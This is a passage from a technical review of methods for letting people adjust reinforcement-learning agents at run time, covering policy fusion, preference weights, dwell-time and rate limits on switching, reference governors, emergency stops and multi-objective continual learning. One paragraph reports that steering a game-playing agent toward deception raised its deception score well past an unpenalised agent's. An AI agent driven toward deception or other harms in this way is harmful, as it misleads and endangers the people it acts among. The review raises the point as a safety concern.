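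Their theorem bounds how far the blend lies from the task policy. It assumes that the task value Q and the preference value Q′ of any action differ by less than ε, and that the temperatures T₁ of the task policy and T₂ of the intent policy differ by less than δ. Then

KL(task‖blend) ≤ log Z + (Q\*δ + εT₁) / (2T₁T₂) + ½ log ζ

where Q\* is the highest task value in the state and ζ is the ratio of the sums that normalise the two Boltzmann distributions. The bound is tight when ε and δ are small, but a small ε means that the person values each action almost exactly as the task does. There is no reason to expect that in the experiments. In the navigation task, for example, reaching the target earns 1, whereas the preference score counts visits in a run of up to 20 steps. The bound derived above, λ times the divergence between the two policies, is simpler and does not require the values to be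 close.

Neither bound is very informative about what the agents in these experiments did, because they always took the most probable action. If a policy changes from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the divergence is only 0.0008, yet the agent goes from always taking the first action to always taking the second. The same kind of jump occurs at the cart's flip point.

The navigation task exposes another weakness of a fixed blend. The agent must reach a target, and the person would like it to pass through a certain region first. The intent policy represents only that the region is good, so it still favours the region after the agent has been there. With the best fixed temperature that Palattuparambil and colleagues found, the agent kept returning to the region and reached the target in only 60% of runs. In an earlier version of the same work, *Zero-shot Personalisation via Dynamic Policy Fusion*,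 Shereef, Karimpanal and Rana report 28% at a lower temperature, which strengthens the intent policy.

Dynamic fusion fixes this by changing the temperature during the run. At each step the agent takes the preference reward of its chosen action, subtracts the average over all the actions it could have taken, and adds the result to a running total g. The temperature of the intent policy is then

T₂ = max(Tmin, Tmax / (1 + exp(−(g − η))))

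where η is a threshold. As g rises above η, the temperature rises and the preference loses influence, and as g falls below it, the preference gains influence. Subtracting the average lets the same rule work when the person wants to avoid something, since an action can then be better than average even if every reward is negative.

The agent takes the most probable action, which is in effect the one with the highest Q + (T₁ / T₂) × Q′. In the navigation task, T₁ is 0.4 and T₂ can range from 1 to 10, with η = 0. The preference's weight, T₁ / T₂, starts at 0.08, falls towards 0.04 as the agent satisfies the preference, and can rise to 0.4 if the agent neglects it.

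| Task and preference | Measure | Task policy alone | Fixed blend | Dynamic fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, visit a region | visits per run | 0.09 | 3.79 | 1.46 |
| | runs reaching the target | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Navigation, avoid a region | visits per run | 0.094 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| | runs reaching the target | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Navigation, visit one and avoid another | visits to the desired region | 0.05 | 1.12 | 0.27 |
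| | runs reaching the target | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Highway, prefer a lane | steps in it, out of 50 | 10.9 | not reported | 25.1 |
| | driving score | 40.3 | not reported | 40.0 |
| Highway, avoid a lane | steps in it, out of 50 | 10.6 | not reported | 0.3 |
| | driving score | 39.6 | not reported | 39.8 |
| Pong, stay near the centre | share of time there | 8% | not reported | 56% |
| | game score | 0.57 | not reported | 0.48 |

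In Highway, when the simulated person wanted one lane and disliked another, the agent's time in the preferred lane rose from 11.8 to 21.5 steps and its time in the disliked lane fell from 9.6 to 0.9, while the driving score dropped from 40.1 to 38.5. These are the η = 0 results as Shereef and colleagues give them. The main Highway table in the longer paper mislabels the η = 2 results as η = 0.

These results are good but have some gaps. The fixed blend did as well as dynamic fusion when the preference was to avoid a region, so the temperature rule matters mainly for preferences that an agent can oversatisfy. In the navigation task with two regions, an average of 0.27 visits means that at least 73% of runs never entered the desired region, so the agent maintained its task performance partly by failing to satisfy the preference. The fixed blend appears only in the navigation results, so the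 evidence that dynamic fusion beats it comes from one small custom environment. *Policy Fusion for Adaptive and Customizable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) had earlier compared fixed methods and found that the best was a weighted average whose weights depended on how uncertain the policies were in each state. This method matched agents trained directly on the combined reward.

Dynamic fusion also needs tuning by hand. In the Highway task with two lane preferences, raising Tmax from 10 to 35 increased the time in the disliked lane from 2.0 to 5.3 steps. The method works only with a fixed list of actions, and Palattuparambil and colleagues note that it does not adapt when a person's preferences change. The temperature changes during a run but the inferred preference stays the same, so a new preference requires new scores and a newly trained intent network.

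### Steering game-playing agents away from harm

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used an average instead, for a base policy that is good at its task but bad in other respects. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark is a set of 134 text-based games in which annotators have marked the choices that involve deception, killing, stealing and other harms. The researchers trained one agent on each of ten test games to collect as many points as possible. They trained a separate classifier for each kind of harm on other games in the set. Each classifier reads the scene and a possible choice and estimates whether the choice involves that harm.

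During play, the classifier's outputs become a second set of probabilities that favours the less harmful choices, and the agent acts on

(1 − λ) × game policy + λ × classifier policy

A person can set λ anywhere from 0 to 1 without retraining. The extended version, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), gives results for several values of λ. It reports points relative to the total available in each game, and scales violations so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

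| Weight of the classifier | Points | All violations | Deception, when steered against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7 | 162 | 142 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 92 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 102 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 99 | 78 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 | 71 |
| 1.0 | 11.9 | 95 | 65 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.2 accounts for 83% of the total reduction in violations and 59% of the total loss in points. Raising it further loses more points and reduces overall violations only slightly, although the particular harm that the agent is steering against keeps falling. At a weight of 1, the agent ignores the game and earns about as many points as the random agent, which gets 12.0. Part of this trade-off exists because some scenes in the games require a violation to continue.

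The curve is less smooth for harms that the classifiers recognise poorly. The unfairness classifier was the least accurate, at 67%, and fairness violations rose from 106 at a weight of 0.4 to 112 at 0.6 before falling again. The better classifiers rarely miss a harm, but even they often flag harmless choices. With only ten games, the reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant.

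Mujtaba and colleagues also compared their method with an agent trained with a penalty for harm. That agent scored 27.7 points with total violations of 106. Steering with a weight of 0.2 led to the same total violations but only 19.2 points. The comparison is a little unfair to steering, because each steered agent targets one harm and the trained agent targets them all. On deception alone, the steered agent did better, with 92 against 98. Still, a designer who can retrain the agent and knows in advance which harms matter may lose much less performance by retraining than by steering.

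Since the method works in either direction, it can also undo earlier training. The agent with the built-in penalty had a deception score of 98, which rose to 162 when the researchers steered it towards deception with a weight λ of 0.8. This was higher than the score of the agent trained only for points. An operator with access to the full range of λ can therefore move an agent far from its tested behaviour. The approach limits the damage only if someone other than the operator sets a maximum weight.

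### How small deviations add up

The bounds above don't determine how low that maximum should be, because they apply to a single decision. An agent makes thousands of decisions, and one deviation can put it in a state where the base policy has no record of success.

Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1 and the base policy always earns 1, for a return of 1 / (1 − γ). The adjusted policy deviates with probability λ at each step. In the worst case, a deviation ruins the rest of the run, so the agent earns nothing from then on. The loss is then

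loss = λ × 1 / (1 − γ(1 − λ)) × 1 / (1 − γ)

where λ is the chance of deviating at a step, 1 / (1 − γ(1 − λ)) is the discounted number of steps at which the agent is still on course, and 1 / (1 − γ) is what it loses by deviating. With γ = 0.99 the base policy's return is 100.

| Chance of deviating per step | Largest loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 84 |
| 0.2 | 96 |

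A cart that follows its tested policy 95% of the time can lose 84% of its return. Keeping the KL divergence from the base policy small doesn't prevent large losses. If the base policy never takes a disastrous action and the adjusted policy takes one once in a hundred steps, the divergence is 0.01, but the cart can lose half its return.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows that the difference between the states two policies visit is at most 2γ / (1 − γ) times the average difference between their action probabilities. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 198. The difference in visited states cannot exceed 2 on this scale, so the bound is uninformative once the policies differ by about one percentage point on average.

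On most tasks, the loss is much smaller than in the worst case. The game-playing agents lost about 35% of their points at a classifier weight of 0.2, where the formula would allow a loss of 96%. The loss depends on whether the agent can recover. If each deviation reduces later rewards by at most c in total, the overall loss is at most λc / (1 − γ), which is 5 out of 100 for λ = 0.05 and c = 1. A cart that drifts a few centimetres and steers back is close to this case, but one that tips over is not. The need to recover is one reason to combine the approach with training from many starting states.

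Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, introduced conservative policy iteration, a training method that improves a policy by mixing in a small share of a better one at each round. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) gives bounds on the change in return that are quadratic in the mixture weight λ. Roughly, the return gains an amount proportional to λ if the new policy's actions are better on average in the states the old policy visits, and loses an amount proportional to λ² because the mixture visits somewhat different states. For a small enough λ, the gain is larger than the loss, so the return rises. This result requires the new policy to be better at the task, but an intent policy has a different aim. If its actions are on average worse for the task, mixing in even the smallest share of it can reduce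 the return.

### When the limit blocks a useful change

Making the limit very tight does not solve the problem, because a limit on distance does not distinguish a harmful change from one that the person needs. A KL limit of 0.01 still permits the disastrous action in the example above. Applied to the cart that drives fast with probability 0.9, the same limit allows the share of careful driving to rise only from 10% to just under 15%, which is too little for an operator who wants slower driving because children are visiting the warehouse.

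Sometimes the base policy produces the very behaviour that a person is trying to stop. *DeRail* (2026) concerns robots that receive a new instruction in the middle of a task, when a trained policy tends to continue along its old path. A correction to the robot's actions made it switch tasks more often at every strength tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. The best version succeeded in 35.4% of switches, at a strength of 0.6. Limiting the strength to 0.1 to stay close to the base policy would have preserved much of the unwanted behaviour. But another version, which pushed the robot away from several other tasks at once, peaked at 23.3% at a strength of 0.4 and became much worse at high strengths.

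The right amount of adjustment also varies between sets of tasks. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of steering a robot policy by adding a correction to its network's internal activity. On one group of tasks, a strength of 0.5 raised the success rate from 82.8% to 88.2%, but a strength of 2 lowered it to 73.2%. On another group, 0.5 had almost no effect, and 2 gave the best result, raising success from 95.4% to 98.8%. A single limit would have been too loose for the first group or too tight for the second. The correction was meant to improve task performance, so an adjustment that expresses a person's preference might behave differently.

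A designer can also choose the desired change first and look for the smallest departure from the original policy that achieves it, rather than limiting the departure and accepting whatever change fits within that limit. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) does this for image generators. For each request, its method finds the lowest steering strength at which the average score reaches a target, and the paper proves that the result is the closest distribution to the original model, in KL divergence, that meets the target. In the example above, if the cart's operator asked for careful driving 30% of the time, the geometric blend would need a mixture weight of about 0.31, and the operator would know that the adjusted policy had a divergence of 0.12 from the base policy.

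Finding the right strength is harder for an agent than for an image generator. A designer can score an image as soon as it is generated, but the effect of a mixture weight on a cart depends on the states the cart then reaches, so the designer has to measure it over whole runs.

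## Limiting how often and how fast settings change

Suppose the warehouse cart passes every test with its speed weight at 0.2 and every test with the weight at 0.8. An operator who alternates between the two settings can still make it lose control, and testing one setting at a time cannot reveal this. Anyone can confirm by multiplying two small matrices that alternating between two stable systems can produce instability. The designer therefore has to control when settings change as well as which settings are available.

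### Two stable settings that are unstable together

Let two numbers describe the cart's state: x, its sideways distance from its line, and y, its heading error, in suitable units. Under setting A, one time step turns (x, y) into (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y). Under setting B, it turns (x, y) into (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y). As matrices, these are

A = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] and B = [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5]

The cart settles to zero under either setting if the operator doesn't switch settings. Starting from (0, 1), setting A produces (2, 0.5), (2, 0.25), (1.5, 0.13), (1, 0.06) and (0.63, 0.03). The total error doubles at first, returns to about its original size after four steps, and is clearly smaller after five. Setting B does the same with x and y swapped.

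If the operator alternates between A and B at every step, the state goes from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.1) and (4.5, 19.1). Setting A turns heading error into sideways error, setting B turns it back, and neither stays active long enough for the halving to offset the growth. The largest eigenvalue of BA is 4.49, so in the long run the error grows by a factor of about 4.49 every two steps.

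If the operator holds each setting for n steps, the growth over a full cycle of 2n steps is

growth = (1 + 8n² + √((1 + 8n²)² − 1)) / 4ⁿ

| Steps per setting | Growth per cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.008 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.14 |

The error still grows slightly with holds of four steps but shrinks with holds of five. The holds can differ in length, because any hold of five steps or more reduces the error by at least 37%. The cart therefore settles as long as no hold is shorter than five steps.

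### Dwell time and average dwell time

A setting's dwell time is how long it stays in force. Multiplying matrices gives the minimum dwell time needed for stability directly, but only for linear systems. A method based on Lyapunov functions, the energy-like quantities that certify that a single policy is stable, also works for nonlinear systems.

Take V_A = x² + 64y² for setting A and V_B = 64x² + y² for setting B. Each step under A multiplies V_A by at most 0.41, and the same holds for B and V_B. At a switch the state stays where it is but the yardstick changes, and the new function can be up to 64 times as large as the old one. At (1, 0), for example, V_A is 1 and V_B is 64. A hold of n steps and the switch before it therefore multiply the measured energy by at most 64 × 0.41ⁿ, which is 1.8 for n = 4 and 0.74 for n = 5. In general, if every function decays at a rate of at least γ and a switch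 multiplies it by at most μ, the system is stable when

dwell time > ln μ / γ

This gives 4.7 steps for the cart, so five are enough. A worse choice of functions, with 16 in place of 64, gives seven steps for the same cart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and how much it overestimates the steps needed depends on how well the functions are chosen.

A fixed minimum is stricter than it has to be. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, allowed occasional quick changes, provided that the number of switches in any interval of length T is at most

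N₀ + T / τ

Here τ is the average dwell time, and N₀, the chatter bound, is the number of extra switches allowed in a burst. With τ = 5 and N₀ = 3, the operator can make up to seven changes in any 20 steps. They proved that switching among stable linear systems is stable for any N₀ if τ is large enough. They also extended the result to nonlinear systems whose Lyapunov functions share a decay rate and a jump factor μ.

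A burst of switches can still make the error large before it shrinks. The four alternating steps in the example contain only three switches, and they multiplied the error by almost 20. A designer also can't reuse a fixed minimum dwell time as an average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a dwell time that guarantees stability as a fixed minimum fails to do so as an average.

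### One margin for learning, delay and switching

An agent that learns while it runs, or that takes time to compute, has less room for switching. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, work out how much less for an AI agent that may adapt its own parameters, choose among controllers and revise its goals. For an agent that adapts and switches, their condition is

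average dwell time > ln μ / (γ − Lρ)

where ρ is the fastest rate at which the parameters change and L measures how strongly such changes affect the Lyapunov functions. Adaptation uses up part of the decay that would otherwise compensate for the switches, so an agent that learns faster has to switch less often. For a frozen agent ρ is zero and the earlier formula returns. Delay has a similar effect. If D is the total delay from sensing, computing and deciding, the denominator becomes γ − βD, where β measures the sensitivity to delay. Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, prove a comparable result for linear systems in which both the measured state and the switching signal arrive late.

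Eslami and Yu estimated γ = 0.609, μ = 2.2, L = 0.8 and β = 2.5 for a small simulated system with two modes. Putting these constants into the combined condition gives the following minimum dwell times.

| Adaptation rate | Delay (s) | Decay left over | Minimum average dwell time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.609 | 1.3 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.489 | 1.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.414 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.359 | 2.2 |
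| 0 | 0.20 | 0.109 | 7.2 |
| 0 | 0.25 | below zero | none suffices |

Increasing the delay from 0.10 to 0.20 seconds more than triples the required dwell time, and at 0.25 seconds the formula can't guarantee stability at any switching rate.

The full version of the condition is a stability budget:

γ > Lρ + L′η + βD + ln μ₁ / τ₁ + ln μ₂ / τ₂

The terms on the right represent the loss of stability from adaptation, gradual changes to the goal or design (at a rate of at most η), delay, switching between controllers, and rearranging the agent's components, for example by adding a planner. All of them reduce the same margin γ. If separate teams build the learning module and the operator's controls, each team can stay within its own limits while their combined effects exceed the margin. Eslami and Yu point out a similar problem in multi-agent systems, where no agent can check the condition alone.

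Their simulation gives the budget some support. Without delay or adaptation, the theory predicts stability for average dwell times above 1.30 seconds, and they report instability only below about 1.2 seconds. However, the caption to their stability map gives the boundary as about 1.35 seconds. If the caption is right, the system was unstable at some dwell times above the predicted threshold. That would mean the constants they estimated from the two modes' matrices were slightly too favourable, but it would not refute the theorem.

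The test of the combined budget is weaker. One run with a margin of +0.217 converged, and another with a margin of −4.662 diverged. Two runs so far apart do not show how accurate the budget is near a margin of zero, where a designer would need it. The simulated budget also left out the term for goal changes, which is the closest to a person's adjustment of intent.

### Hysteresis and rate limits

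Either a timer or a gap between two thresholds can enforce a dwell time. In the rule that Eslami and Yu propose, the agent computes a decision score from its state. It switches to the first controller when the score rises to h, switches to the second when the score falls to −h, and otherwise keeps the current one. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to keep the heating from rapidly switching on and off. If the score changes by at most M per second, it takes at least 2h / M seconds to cross the gap, so this is the minimum time between switches. For a dwell time of 1.3 seconds and M = 0.5, h has to be at least 0.325.

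Hespanha and Morse analyse a version that compares ratios, in which a supervisor replaces the current controller only when another one is better by a fixed proportion. The same idea works for the cart with two plans, which switched between careful and fast driving at a speed weight of about 0.58. If the cart changes plan only when the other plan scores at least 5% higher, it switches to the fast plan at 0.61 and back to the careful plan at 0.56. An operator who moves the weight back and forth between 0.57 and 0.60 then no longer makes the cart change plan.

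Hysteresis alone is not enough when a person holds the control, because the proof assumes that the decision score changes at a limited speed, and a person can flick a slider from 0.3 to 0.9 and back in less than a second. The designer has to add that limit, for instance by letting the weight that reaches the policy change by at most 0.025 per second. Crossing the gap between 0.56 and 0.61 then takes about two seconds.

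A rate limit makes the setting change smoothly, but the behaviour may still change abruptly. When the operator adjusts a target speed, the cart's behaviour changes more or less smoothly because it passes through the speeds in between. With preference weights, the cart still jumps from one plan to the other when the weight reaches the threshold. The limit only makes these jumps rarer, and it makes the cart slower to respond to the operator.

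### When the person reacts to old behaviour

The slower response matters because the operator reacts to what the cart does. Eslami and Yu analyse changes that the agent makes itself and treat human input as an external signal. Their budget therefore doesn't account for an operator whose next command depends on the agent's last response. Such an operator creates a second closed loop around the first, and this outer loop can oscillate even if the agent is stable at every setting.

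Suppose the operator wants a certain speed, and at every step moves the slider so as to remove a share k of the error. The cart obeys at once, but the operator sees its speed as it was d steps ago, so

next error = current error − k × (error d steps ago)

The error dies out only if k is below 2 sin(π / (4d + 2)).

| Delay in steps | Largest stable correction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
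| 3 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.28 |

Correcting 80% of the visible error at each step is sensible when there is no delay, since each step leaves only a fifth of the previous error. With a delay of two steps, the same correction makes the error grow. If the cart has been driving 1 m/s too slowly for a while, the error goes from 1 to 0.2, −0.6, −1.4 and −1.56, then back up through zero to 2.15, and the swings keep getting larger. The operator overshoots because the cart still looks slow after the correction has worked, and so corrects the same error again.

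A dwell time also helps here by letting the operator see the full effect of each correction before making the next. If the software accepts a correction only every three steps, the error falls from 1 to 0.2 to 0.04. The dwell time for a human operator should therefore be longer than a person takes to see the result of a change, even if the agent alone could tolerate faster switching. With the same two-step delay, a hesitant operator who removes only 30% of the visible error at a time will bring the error toward zero without an enforced wait.

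Aviation engineers have studied this loop in the most detail, because pilots and aircraft can drive each other into oscillation. According to *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022), they usually simulate the pilot with a mathematical model, such as McRuer's well-known crossover model. Most of these models are fixed, but real pilots adjust to the aircraft, so the paper proposes a model that adapts and includes the reaction delay. *Modeling, Control and Human-In-The-Loop Stability Analysis of an Elastic Quadrotor* (2020) models the operator of a flexible drone as a simple controller with a reaction delay and derives limits on the operator's behaviour within which the whole loop stays stable. *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs* (2017) examines how the physical limits of an aircraft's actuators can delay its response to the pilot. A rate limit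 on a slider adds the same kind of lag, so setting it too low may cause the over-correction it was meant to prevent.

These models describe someone who tracks a visible target from moment to moment. A person who turns a preference dial may instead watch for half a minute before deciding that the cart still drives too roughly. The logic of the example should still apply, but values of k and d measured in cockpits probably do not.

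### Letting software choose the moment

A fixed wait that is long enough to make every change safe is longer than most changes need. The software can instead calculate a separate wait for each change. Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, study a linear system with several modes whose dynamics are unknown at the start. Someone outside the system decides which mode comes next, and the algorithm decides when to switch and how to control the system until then. In their motivating example, a physician chooses the next treatment, and the patient must stay on the current one long enough for the change to be safe. On the cart, the operator would choose the setting and the software would choose when it takes effect.

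The algorithm estimates each mode's dynamics from data, along with a margin of error. When it has enough data to be confident that a learned controller is stable, it uses that controller, and otherwise it uses a fallback that is known to be stable. It then calculates how long to remain in the present mode:

hold ≥ (ln q₁ + ln q₂ − ln α) / −ln(1 − v)

Here q₁ and q₂ measure how unevenly the Lyapunov functions of the current and next modes weight different directions of error. The current mode's function is guaranteed to fall by at least a fraction v at each step, and α, a number below 1, is the factor by which the expected squared state must shrink between switches, apart from an allowance for noise. The required wait depends on both modes, so it can be longer before a switch from A to B than before one from A to C.

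They also bound the regret, meaning the extra cost compared with an algorithm that knew the dynamics from the start. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows with the number of switches to the power 3/4, plus the number of "malignant" switches, which tend to raise the cost of later ones. If malignant switches are rare, the bound on the extra cost per switch halves when the number of switches rises 16-fold, so the algorithm gets better with practice at choosing when to switch and which controller to use. In the earlier *Learn and Control while Switching* (2022), Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort let an external schedule set both the modes and the switching times, and had to assume that the schedule was slow enough.

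The guarantee applies only if the dynamics are linear and the designer supplies a stable fallback controller and a fairly accurate first estimate for every mode. The waits can also be far too long. For the matrices A and B above, with the squared error as the cost and α = 0.99, the formula gives a hold of 66 steps, although five are enough. This calculation assumes perfect knowledge of both matrices, so the excess isn't caused by learning.

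### Reference governors

A reference governor reduces the change instead of postponing it. It sits between the operator and the agent and alters a command only if the command would lead to a violation of some limit. *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance* (2021) describes it as a safety supervisor for set-points that come from a human operator or a planner. Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2016), in *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints*, survey the field. In the standard version, the governor computes at each step

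applied command = last applied command + κ × (requested command − last applied command)

and makes κ as large as possible between 0 and 1, subject to one test: if the applied command stayed constant forever, the predicted behaviour would stay within every limit. With κ = 1 the request passes unchanged, and with κ = 0 the system keeps the last command, which has already passed the test.

Garone and colleagues illustrate this with a body that has to move to a requested position without exceeding a limit of 0.1 on the control force. The controller's initial force is 0.917 times the requested distance, so a request to move by 0.5 from rest would produce a force of 0.46, more than four times the limit. The governor at first passes on a request of only about 0.11, or 22% of the distance, and releases the rest as the body starts to move. It leaves harmless commands unchanged, whereas an ordinary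 smoothing filter would delay every command. If the operator's request stays constant and is comfortably within the limits, the applied command reaches it in finite time.

An early version of the safety filter scaled the request by κ and ignored the last applied command. Engineers abandoned it because it could oscillate, so such a filter can cause the instability it is meant to prevent.

A governor requires a closed loop that is already stable for any constant command and whose behaviour the designer can predict. For a robot with a neural policy, the prediction would probably have to come from a simulator, and the governor would be only as reliable as that simulator. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) describes a further problem that arises with continued learning. The standard governor can choose only commands on the line between the last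 command and the requested one. If the last command is unsafe under an updated model, that line may contain no safe command, so the paper develops a governor that can search elsewhere.

Other filters leave the command unchanged and correct the agent's actions. *A safety governor for learning explicit MPC controllers from data* (2025) does this for a neural network that imitates a conventional planning controller, and *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) does it for an aircraft with a learned component. In one run, the aircraft received commands at about 35 and 65 seconds that would have tilted it beyond its limits, and the filter kept it within them by letting it deviate from the commands. This protects the machine, but an operator who sees the aircraft deviate may well respond with a larger command. With a governor that changes the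 command, the designer can at least display the applied command next to the requested one.

### Constants that nobody knows

The formulas need a decay rate and a jump factor, which are usually unknown for a neural policy. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) computes dwell times automatically, but it needs the system's equations. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that their bounds may be hard to verify for complex decision processes such as those of large language models.

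Designers can instead measure the limit by alternating settings in a simulator at faster and faster rates until the system becomes unstable, much as Eslami and Yu mapped the stability of their small system. This gives a tested limit, not a proof, but it avoids relying on a formula that gives 66 steps when five are enough. The test has to run for a long time or measure the growth of the error directly. With holds of four steps, the cart's error grows by only 0.8% per cycle and takes about 700 steps to double, so a tester who watches for falls in runs of 100 steps would wrongly call that rate safe. The test should also include irregular timing, since an operator will not switch settings at regular intervals.

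### New goals move the target

The convergence results above assume that every setting drives the system to the same point. This is reasonable when the settings are two ways of following the same line, but a new goal usually changes where the system settles. If the operator changes the target speed from 1 to 3 m/s, a cart that has settled at 1 m/s is now 2 m/s from its target. The old Lyapunov function is then zero and the new one is positive, so no finite jump factor μ relates them. The theorem behind the stability budget does not cover this case either, because it includes the goal among the variables that converge to zero. It therefore describes goal changes that fade away, whereas an operator's new goal is meant to last.

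Veer and Poulakakis (2018) give a weaker guarantee for this case in *Ultimate Boundedness for Switched Systems with Multiple Equilibria Under Disturbances*. They were motivated by legged robots that change gait, since each gait has its own equilibrium. They assume that each mode is stable and that a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded error. If the average dwell time is long enough, the state eventually enters a bounded region that contains all the targets and stays there. The region grows with the disturbances, and it does not shrink to a point even when there are none.

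Suppose the cart halves its distance from the target speed at every step while the operator alternates between 1 and 3 m/s. With one step per setting, its speed alternates between 1.67 and 2.33 m/s and never gets close to either target. With five steps per setting, it comes within about 0.06 m/s of each. More generally, *Dwell time for switched systems with multiple equilibria on a finite time-interval* (2017) gives a dwell time that keeps the system within any chosen distance of an ideal set of states. So when goals change, the dwell time also determines whether the agent reaches the requested goal before the next request.

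The cart in this last example never leaves the range from 1 to 3 m/s, however fast the operator switches. *Sufficient Stability Conditions for a Class of Switched Systems* (2023) works through a similar system, with three targets that share the same linear dynamics, and proves that it stays bounded with no dwell time, although an earlier method had required one. In linear systems, runaway growth requires a change in how the system responds to errors, as between A and B, so moving only the target cannot cause it. For a learned agent, this suggests that designers should worry more about settings that reweight objectives or swap policies than about those that set a destination or speed. This is only a rule of thumb, because a neural policy may respond quite differently to errors when its target changes. A system that stays bounded can also be unsafe, for example if the region it stays in contains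 a shelf.

### Emergency stops

Someone who sees a child step into the aisle cannot wait for a dwell time to end before changing a setting. Hespanha and Morse raise a related problem with fixed dwell times, which force the system to keep even the wrong controller for the whole period. In a nonlinear system, the state can grow without limit in that time.

An average dwell time permits a few quick changes, so it already leaves room for a stop. The designer can implement it by giving the operator an allowance of N₀ changes and adding one back every τ seconds, up to N₀. If ordinary adjustments can never use the last change in the allowance, a stop is always available. Instability comes from repeated switching, and a cart that stops and stays stopped adds only one switch. Placing the wait before the restart prevents an operator who alternates between stop and go from setting off the growth seen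 in the example.

A reference governor needs a similar exception, since it might replace an abrupt stop with a gentler one to stay within an acceleration limit. This may be right if an abrupt stop would tip a cart onto someone, but it is wrong if the limit only protects the cargo. The designer has to decide in advance which limits a stop may break. The stop also has to work from every state in which someone might press the button, including full speed with a top-heavy load, and no rule about timing can ensure that.

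## Letting the agent keep learning from the adjustments

An adjustment is also information the agent can learn from, although the approaches so far treat it as something to withstand. If an operator lowers the cart's speed weight whenever it carries glass, the cart could learn to slow down for glass by itself. On this view, frequent adjustments mean that the agent has not yet learned what the person wants, and the best way to avoid the trouble they cause is to need fewer of them. The designer also doesn't have to foresee every setting, because the agent can learn about a new one when somebody first uses it.

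But the agent's parameters now change while people rely on it. Under Eslami and Yu's stability budget, an agent that learns faster has less margin left for switching. Learning can also cause failures that don't occur in a frozen agent.

### How a change of weights upsets a learner

Many agents learn a Q-value for each action, which estimates the return from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. After each step, the agent moves its estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It also stores its steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from the buffer, so it can use each step many times.

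If the cart has learned at a speed weight of 0.2, its estimates have settled near 3.6 for the fast plan and 8.2 for the careful one. When the operator changes the weight to 0.8, the correct values become 8.4 and 5.8, so the cart ranks the plans in the wrong order until it relearns their values. Keeping a separate estimate for each objective, as successor features do, removes only part of the error, because each estimate is still based on the agent continuing to choose what was best under the old weights.

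The replay buffer is also out of date, because it contains almost only careful driving. As the network trains for 0.8, it overwrites the parameters that produced careful driving, so the cart has to relearn it when the operator returns to 0.2.

In 2005, Natarajan and Tadepalli proposed a remedy in which the agent stores each policy it learns and, when the weights change, continues from the stored policy that scores best under the new ones. This worked for problems small enough to list every state in a table. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) addressed the same problem for neural networks that learn from images.

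### Training on current and past weights together

Their conditioned network takes the weights as an input and outputs one Q-value per objective for each action. For every stored step, training reduces

loss = ½ × (error at the current weights + error at randomly chosen past weights)

The first term makes the agent learn quickly what the person wants now, and the second keeps training its response to earlier settings. The same recorded step can be used in both terms because the weights do not affect how an action changed the state or what reward it earned on each objective, so a step recorded at a speed weight of 0.2 can help train the response to a weight of 0.8.

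The other part of the method, diverse experience replay, determines which experience is kept. An ordinary buffer discards its oldest contents, but this method moves the oldest complete run to a second buffer, only if its returns add to the variety of those already there. A run with returns of (5, 9) can then remain stored through hundreds of later runs with returns of (10, 2). The buffer stores whole runs because the value of a reward at the end has to pass back through every earlier step, which a missing step would prevent.

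Abels and colleagues tested this in Minecart, a simulated game in which a cart digs two kinds of ore at five mines and sells them at its base. The weights are the prices of the ores and fuel, and a different policy is best in each of seven price ranges. In one test, the prices jumped to random new values every 50,000 steps. In the other, they moved gradually towards a new random target every ten episodes. The table gives the average regret per episode over ten runs. Regret is how far the agent's return fell short of the best possible return.

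| Method | Sudden changes | Sudden, with diverse replay | Gradual changes | Gradual, with diverse replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that does not receive the weights | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.430 |
| Separate stored networks | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.718 | 0.746 |
| Conditioned, trained on current weights | 0.347 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.240 |
| Conditioned, trained on random past weights | 0.288 | 0.220 | 0.278 | 0.287 |
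| Conditioned, trained on both | 0.253 | 0.180 | 0.222 | 0.219 |

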